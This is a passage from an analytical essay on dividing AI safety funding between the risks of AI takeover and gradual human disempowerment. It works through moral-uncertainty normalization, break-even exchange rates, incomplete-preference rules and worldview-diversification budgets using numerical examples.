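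Szabo and colleagues give the example of a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the room on the right. The room on the left is closed, and there is a 50% chance that four residents are inside. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory under which going left is worth −1 and going right is worth −2. It has 1% credence in a theory of absolute duties under which they are worth −10,000 and −1,000. The expected values are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right and in effect ignores the theory in which it has 99% credence. To prevent this, they propose methods that limit the influence of extreme values, such as choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted median.

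Suppose the same numbers are deaths, and the robot is uncertain only about the building. It is 99% likely that one person will die if the robot goes left and two if it goes right. But there is a 1% chance that the building contains explosives, in which case 10,000 people will die if it goes left and 1,000 if it goes right. Going right saves about 89 lives on average. Few people would call that choice fanatical, or say the robot had given too little weight to the hypothesis that there were no explosives. Range and variance normalization would both send the robot left, because with two options they always favor the one that is better under the more probable hypothesis.

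The numbers are the same in both cases, but in the second they all count deaths. Rescaling them would mean that a death matters less if there are explosives in the building. Moral theories may have no common unit, and then rescaling doesn't discard any real information. A funder with one set of values has a common unit for the two threat models, even if finding k takes some work.

People who believe in different threat models may deserve equal say. An organization could have good reasons to let each group of staff influence part of its budget. This treats the staff fairly without assuming that every danger has the same amount at stake.

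Someone might reasonably refuse to let a one-in-a-billion threat model with astronomically high stakes determine the whole budget. The objection is to using expected value for tiny probabilities, and it applies to asteroids as much as to AI. Normalization isn't a suitable answer because it also erases the ordinary differences between dangers with credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

### Averaging over threat models first

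Variance voting is most defensible when the funder uses it only for moral disagreement. The funder first averages over the threat models within each moral view, using that view's own k, and then normalizes across only the moral views that can't be compared in any other way.

The practice of merging before voting comes from advice about moral theories. *Moral Uncertainty* describes a procedure that merges each group of comparable theories by taking their expected choiceworthiness, gives the merged theory their combined credence, and then votes. Ecoffet and Lehman also recommend merging comparable theories into one "virtual" theory. Threat models assessed within a single moral view are comparable in this sense because the value of every outcome is on one scale.

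Of the two views from earlier, the welfare view treats comfortable disempowerment as a small loss and has a k of 0.05, while the self-government view has a k of 0.8. Suppose for this test that we can't tell from their content how the two views compare. Averaging over the threat models gives these expected values.

| Agenda | Welfare view | Self-government view |
|---|---|---|
| A: alignment research | 2.42 | 2.72 |
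| B: institutional safeguards | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| C: monitoring of AI systems | 1.32 | 3.12 |
| Standard deviation | 0.91 | 0.21 |

Equalizing the variance multiplies the self-government view's values by about 4.3. With equal credence in the two views, C scores highest. It is second on both views, and only slightly behind B on the self-government view, while A is last on that view and B is last on the other.

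This method passes the test that variance voting failed. If we divide all the takeover scores by 100 before averaging, B becomes the best agenda on both views, and no rescaling of the views can change that. The funder still uses the information about what each agenda achieves, and does without only the comparison between the moral views, which we assumed was unavailable.

Adding an agenda that is worst on every view can still change which agenda is chosen. The reckless delegate project has the lowest expected value on both views, at −2.3 on the welfare view and −0.8 on the self-government view. Adding it reduces the multiplier from 4.3 to about 1.05 and changes the choice from C to A.

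The two-stage method can also respond to evidence in the wrong direction. Suppose the funder has a credence of 0.6 in the welfare view and 0.4 in the self-government view. If the two threat models are equally likely, the method chooses A. If the funder's credence in takeover then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the method switches to C, even though A does the most against takeover. At 0.7 it switches back to A. This happens because, when the credence in takeover is 0.6, the two dangers nearly cancel out on the self-government view. That leaves only small differences between the agendas, which normalization then magnifies.

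*Moral Uncertainty* rejects the merge-first procedure because of cases like this, and tentatively prefers to normalize before averaging over the facts. The funder would normalize each moral view once, over the same list of futures (flourishing, disempowerment and extinction), and use the resulting scale for every threat model. New proposals and new evidence about AI would then no longer affect how the views compare, but a threat that is hard to prevent would still count for less.

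The funder still has to choose a weight for each future, and these weights can determine the choice between A and C, as the previous section showed. Adding another future to the list, such as an AI-supported dictatorship, could change the multiplier again.

Under some voting rules, the result also depends on whether the funder counts similar moral views as one theory or several. Ecoffet and Lehman show this with a rule that gives each theory a budget in proportion to its credence and makes its number of votes the square root of that budget. A theory with 60% credence beats one with 40%, by about 0.77 votes to 0.63. But if the losing theory is split into two versions with 20% credence each, they have 0.89 votes between them and win, even though both assign the options the same values as the original theory. Variance voting avoids this because it multiplies votes by credence, so two versions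 with identical values have the same combined influence as the original.

Variance voting can give different results depending on whether the funder treats slightly different versions of a moral view as one view or several. Suppose the funder has a credence of 0.8 in the self-government view and 0.2 in the welfare view, and normalizes over the three agendas. If the funder treats self-government as one view with a k of 0.8, variance voting favors B. If the funder splits it into two equally likely versions, with k at 0.7 and 0.9, and normalizes each separately, variance voting favors C. If the versions agree about how bad extinction is, they are comparable, and the funder should merge them and choose B. But moral views differ by degrees, and there is no rule for how different two of them must be before the funder should normalize them separately.

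That decision also matters for the original two views. With equal credences, the funder chooses A if the views agree about how bad extinction is, but C if they are incomparable and the funder normalizes over the agendas.

Some moral views don't fit the method. One example is the view that we should always guard against the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Under the book's proposal, the funder would use this view's values for the three futures but ignore its rule about risk and average over the threat models as usual. *Moral Uncertainty* accepts this because it regards such rules as part of a theory of rational choice, not of morality. A funder who puts preventing extinction first for moral reasons may not accept that distinction.

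## Choosing agendas without an agreed exchange rate

A funder who distrusts every method of calculating k may still be confident that k lies within some range. For example, a funder might be sure that losing all human influence is at least half as bad as extinction, but no worse than extinction. If takeover means extinction and every point of influence matters equally, k is between 0.5 and 1. Whether this range is enough to choose an agenda depends on the funder's credences and on what the agendas achieve.

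### Break-even rates

Let p be the credence in fast takeover, so that 1 − p is the credence in gradual disempowerment. Agenda A (alignment research) then has an expected value of 4p + (1 − p)k, and agenda C (monitoring) has 2p + 6(1 − p)k. The two are equal at

k = 0.4 × p / (1 − p),

and C is better above that point. C gives way to agenda B (institutional safeguards) at

k = 0.5 × p / (1 − p).

| Credence in fast takeover | A is best if k is | C is best if k is | B is best if k is |
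|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| 0.6 | below 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| 0.8 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 2 | above 2 |

Both thresholds are proportional to p / (1 − p), the odds of takeover, so doubling the odds has the same effect on the ranking as halving k.

For the funder whose k is between 0.5 and 1, A is best at a credence of 0.8 and B is best at a credence of 0.5, though B ties with C if k is exactly 0.5. At 0.6, any of the three could be best.

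If this funder doesn't know whether to trust a forecast that puts the credence at 0.5 or one that puts it at 0.8, finding out which is better would decide between A and B. Finding the exact value of k would barely help, because each forecast gives the same answer for every k in the range. Another funder might be fairly sure that the credence is between 0.55 and 0.65, but have no idea where k lies between 0.3 and 1.2. Narrowing the credence within that range wouldn't decide between A and B, but learning k could, since a k of 0.4 favors A at every credence in the range and a k of 1 favors B.

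The first funder's odds vary by a factor of four and their k by a factor of two, while the second funder's odds vary by a factor of about 1.5 and their k by a factor of four. As a rough guide, a funder does better to investigate whichever quantity varies by the larger factor, unless it would be much harder to narrow down. Forecasts matter more when one threat model is already the clear favorite, because a small change in a high credence changes the odds a lot. For example, raising a credence from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the odds from 9 to 19.

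A funder could try to avoid a range by averaging the possible values of k. This is reasonable if the doubt is about facts, such as whether people would die out after losing their influence. If the doubt is moral, the average depends on how the funder puts the moral views on a common scale, as it did with the welfare and self-government views. The funder may then still be left with a range.

### Rejecting only what is worse at every rate

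One agenda dominates another if it does at least as well under every threat model and better under at least one. Monitoring dominates the AI delegates in this sense. The funder can reject a dominated agenda whatever the value of k.

With a range for k, the funder can rule out more agendas. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a rule called maximality. Under this rule, one option counts as at least as good as another only if it has at least as high an expected utility under every probability distribution the person considers admissible. Since k affects the ranking just as the probabilities do, the same rule works for exchange rates. The funder rejects an agenda if some other agenda is better at every admissible rate, and keeps the rest.

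With a credence of 0.6 and k between 0.5 and 1, this rule rejects none of the three agendas. If the funder can raise the lower bound on k to 0.65, C beats A across the whole range, so the rule rejects A. The funder still can't choose between B and C, but no longer has to investigate alignment research. Unlike variance voting, this rule compares A, B and C the same way whether or not anyone proposes the reckless delegate project.

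A stricter rule, E-admissibility, keeps only the options that are best under at least one admissible distribution. Suppose monitoring preserved 5 points of influence instead of 6. It would beat A if k were above 0.75 and B if k were below 0.6. Maximality would keep monitoring because neither A nor B would be better at every rate, but E-admissibility would reject it because it would never be the best of the three. Rejecting it is better if the funder can divide the money and half the money achieves half as much, because spending half on A and half on B would remove 2 points of takeover probability, the same as monitoring, and preserve 5.5 points of influence instead of 5.

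A funder can set the range using a few comparisons it finds easy. If it would rather remove one point of takeover probability than preserve one point of influence, k is below 1. If it would rather preserve two points of influence than remove one point of takeover probability, k is above 0.5. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* describes robust methods, in which an option is "necessarily preferred" to another if it ranks at least as high in every model consistent with the person's answers. The range can also cover the values of several people, in which case an organization would reject an agenda only if all its staff agreed that the same alternative was better. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) lists disagreement among decision makers as one reason preferences can be incomplete.

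A range may reflect ignorance or real incomparability. If a funder has a value of k but hasn't worked it out, more questions could narrow the range. But if the funder's values don't rank disempowerment precisely against takeover, more questions could produce meaningless numbers. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer proposed testing whether a person would pay a small amount to postpone the choice. They treat willingness to pay as a sign that the person can't yet compare the options, though it wouldn't show whether more thought would help.

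Even a wide range for k can be enough to approve or reject a single proposal. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests funding a project enthusiastically if it lowers existential risk for less than about $5.4 million per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point), and rejecting it if it costs more than roughly $3 billion per basis point. Both figures are rough. The first is the money available for reducing existential risk divided by the size of the risk, and the second is based on the largest effort humanity could plausibly mobilize. Suppose a project lowers the probability of complete disempowerment by one basis point for $2 million. If k is between 0.5 and 1, that is equivalent to paying $2 million to $4 million per basis point of takeover risk, so the funder should approve it without needing a more precise k. These thresholds don't help a funder choose among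 several projects that all pass.

### Investments that help in every scenario

A common piece of advice is to choose whatever helps in many possible futures. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (April 2026) recommend this for planning around artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND. They define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They want governments to prioritize technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track AI capabilities, and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technical approach.

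Those scenarios differ mostly in when AGI arrives and how people build it. A team that can evaluate dangerous AI systems prevents much the same harm in 2030 as in 2050, so its usefulness is fairly easy to compare across scenarios. Takeover and disempowerment are different harms, so applying the advice to threat models requires assumptions about k.

In the example, monitoring is the agenda that helps substantially in both cases. If the advice means that monitoring is the best choice, it holds only if k is between 0.4 and 0.5 when the credence in takeover is 0.5, between 0.6 and 0.75 when it is 0.6, and between 1.6 and 2 when it is 0.8. At each credence, the top of the range is only 25% above the bottom. Being useful in every scenario is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to think an agenda is best.

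Sarma and colleagues give no exchange rate and say that decision makers have to bring their own values. They argue that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is much worse than being too early in building the means to evaluate it. They also report the opposing argument that resources devoted to speculative scenarios are unavailable for other uses, and that reasoning like theirs could justify almost any amount of precaution. Their comparison is between acting too early and acting too late, so it doesn't help to rank takeover against disempowerment.

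Their advice is easier to defend as a way to avoid large mistakes, since they recommend strategies that perform "reasonably well" across plausible futures. With a credence of 0.6 and k between 0.5 and 1, monitoring is at most 0.4 expected points of takeover probability behind the best agenda, while institutional safeguards can be 0.6 behind and alignment research 1.2. If k could be as high as 2, monitoring could be 2 points behind, but institutional safeguards would still be at most 0.6 behind. With a lower limit of 0.5 for k, monitoring is the safest choice only if the upper limit is below about 1.13.

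A small improvement in monitoring would make the advice correct across the whole range. If monitoring preserved 7 points of influence instead of 6, its expected value would be 1.2 + 2.8k. Monitoring would then tie with A at k = 0.5, tie with B at k = 1 and beat both in between. The funder may therefore learn more from carefully studying what monitoring achieves than from trying again to find k.

### Splitting the budget

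A funder who can't choose between A and B might give half the money to each. If half the money achieves half as much, the split removes 2 points of takeover probability and preserves 5.5 points of influence. Monitoring removes the same 2 points and preserves 6, so it is better at every exchange rate k. When returns are constant and k is fixed, splitting never beats the best single agenda, though it can reduce the largest possible mistake.

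Splitting is much more attractive if returns diminish. Suppose an agenda's achievements grow with the square root of its funding, so that a quarter of the money achieves half as much. Suppose also that the agendas don't interfere with one another. With a credence of 0.6, the best allocations are as follows.

| k | A: alignment research | B: institutional safeguards | C: monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
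| 0.5 | 41% | 24% | 35% |
| 1 | 21% | 43% | 35% |

Doubling k moves about a fifth of the budget from A to B. With constant returns, it would move the whole budget. An error in k also does less harm. If the funder uses the first allocation and k turns out to be 1, they achieve only about 3% less than they could have. If they had put everything into A under constant returns, they would have achieved 30% less. So when returns diminish strongly, the funder can do well with a rough estimate of k.

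It is hard to tell how strongly returns diminish in AI safety. Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest funders, was on track in September 2026 to commit more than $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $351 million in 2025 (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It was still finding many grants it was excited about, which suggests that returns hadn't fallen sharply, but it also said that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Most of its AI teams hedge across different arrival dates for transformative AI, and one plans specifically for an early arrival, but hedging on timing doesn't settle how to divide money between takeover and disempowerment.

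### Separate budgets for separate worldviews

Another argument for splitting is that some goods can't be compared at all. *Worldview Diversification* explains why Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, divides its resources among several worldviews, or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. People who disagree about whose welfare counts, or over what period, may have no neutral way to decide who is right. Coefficient Giving doubts that even the value of saving a human life today could serve as a common measure. It therefore generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It accepts that this won't maximize impact by any single standard, and admits that the philosophical claim behind the policy is controversial.

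The policy has four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Takeover and gradual disempowerment both fall under global catastrophic risk, which covers events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently curtail humanity's potential. The argument therefore doesn't by itself justify separate budgets for AI threat models. That would require showing that the two threat models involve incomparable values, but most of the difference between them is factual.

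Within a worldview, Coefficient Giving does convert between units. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) compares its own global health grants with those recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The two organizations estimate cost-effectiveness differently, so staff compared their estimates for the same grants and used a conversion factor, which they raised from 1.18 to 1.6 in 2025. They then chose an amount that they expected to make the last dollar about equally valuable in both places. A funder could treat k the same way, as a rough figure to use now and revise later. But that revision was large, and the same 36% increase in k would move it from the bottom of monitoring's range to above the top.

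In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objects that fixed budgets imply inconsistent exchange rates. The argument concerns an annual budget for each cause, but it also applies to threat models, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one manager has money for preventing takeover and another has the same amount for preserving influence. Each picks whichever of two projects does more for their own cause.

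| Budget | Project chosen | Project rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing takeover | (1, 0) | (0.9, 5) |
| Preserving influence | (0, 4) | (0.5, 3.9) |
| Total | (1, 4) | (1.4, 8.9) |

Each pair lists points of takeover probability removed, then points of influence preserved. The rejected pair is better on both measures. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the first manager's choice makes sense only if k is below 0.03, and the second's only if k is above 7.5. A funder who applied the same k to both decisions, whatever its value, would not have chosen the worse pair. Economists call switching to the better pair a Pareto improvement because it improves at least one measure and worsens none.

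Sempere thinks funders should estimate how much they value progress in each area and use the same relative values everywhere. He concedes that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative long-term work, but guesses that better ones would cost a large foundation less than $10 million. In a comment on Sempere's post, Michael St. Jules replied that this proposal assumes away the main difficulty, which is that moral theories have no agreed common scale. St. Jules also argued that budgets should be assigned to moral views, not to causes. Under a view that values both animals and people, a funder wouldn't spend a fortune on the last surviving animal merely because the money was in an animal budget.

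Giving each moral view a budget removes one source of waste but not all of it. Suppose the welfare view (k = 0.05) and the self-government view (k = 0.8) each control half the money, with constant returns and a credence of 0.6 in takeover. If each view funds its favorite agenda, A gets one half and B the other. This split is worth 1.31 on the welfare view and 2.96 on the self-government view. Putting all the money into monitoring would be better on both views, at 1.32 and 3.12. St. Jules favors letting representatives of the different theories trade with or borrow from one another. Here both representatives should agree to pool their money for monitoring, and they could do so without agreeing on how the views compare. Sempere accepts that trading could fix the flaw, but dislikes that the resulting exchange rate could depend on who negotiates better.

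Richard Ngo pointed out in another comment that people worried about AI might become more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from the other budgets. Separate budgets exist partly to protect each view in case another is badly wrong, and unlimited borrowing would remove that protection.

Coefficient Giving also has practical reasons for diversifying, including diminishing returns. If each worldview has only a few excellent opportunities, putting everything into one means funding weak projects there while leaving strong ones elsewhere unfunded. This is a good reason to spread money, but it doesn't answer Sempere, because a funder with a single k would also spread it. That funder would move money between agendas until the last dollar did equal good in each, and would change the split whenever the opportunities changed.

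The other main reason is learning, since working in several areas lets Coefficient Giving expand quickly in whichever one new evidence favors, and lessons from one area can help in another. Suppose k is 1 and the credence in takeover is 0.8, so that A is best today. If new evidence lowers the credence to 0.5, B will be worth 5, compared with 4 for C and 2.5 for A. But the funder can move money to B only if organizations that know how to build institutional safeguards still exist. Karthik Tadepalli made a related point in reply to Sempere, that organizations can hardly operate if their field's funding swings between $20 million and $300 million from one year to the next. Sempere agreed, and suggested rebalancing every few years instead of constantly. For these reasons, a funder can give B enough to survive and still use the same k for every grant.
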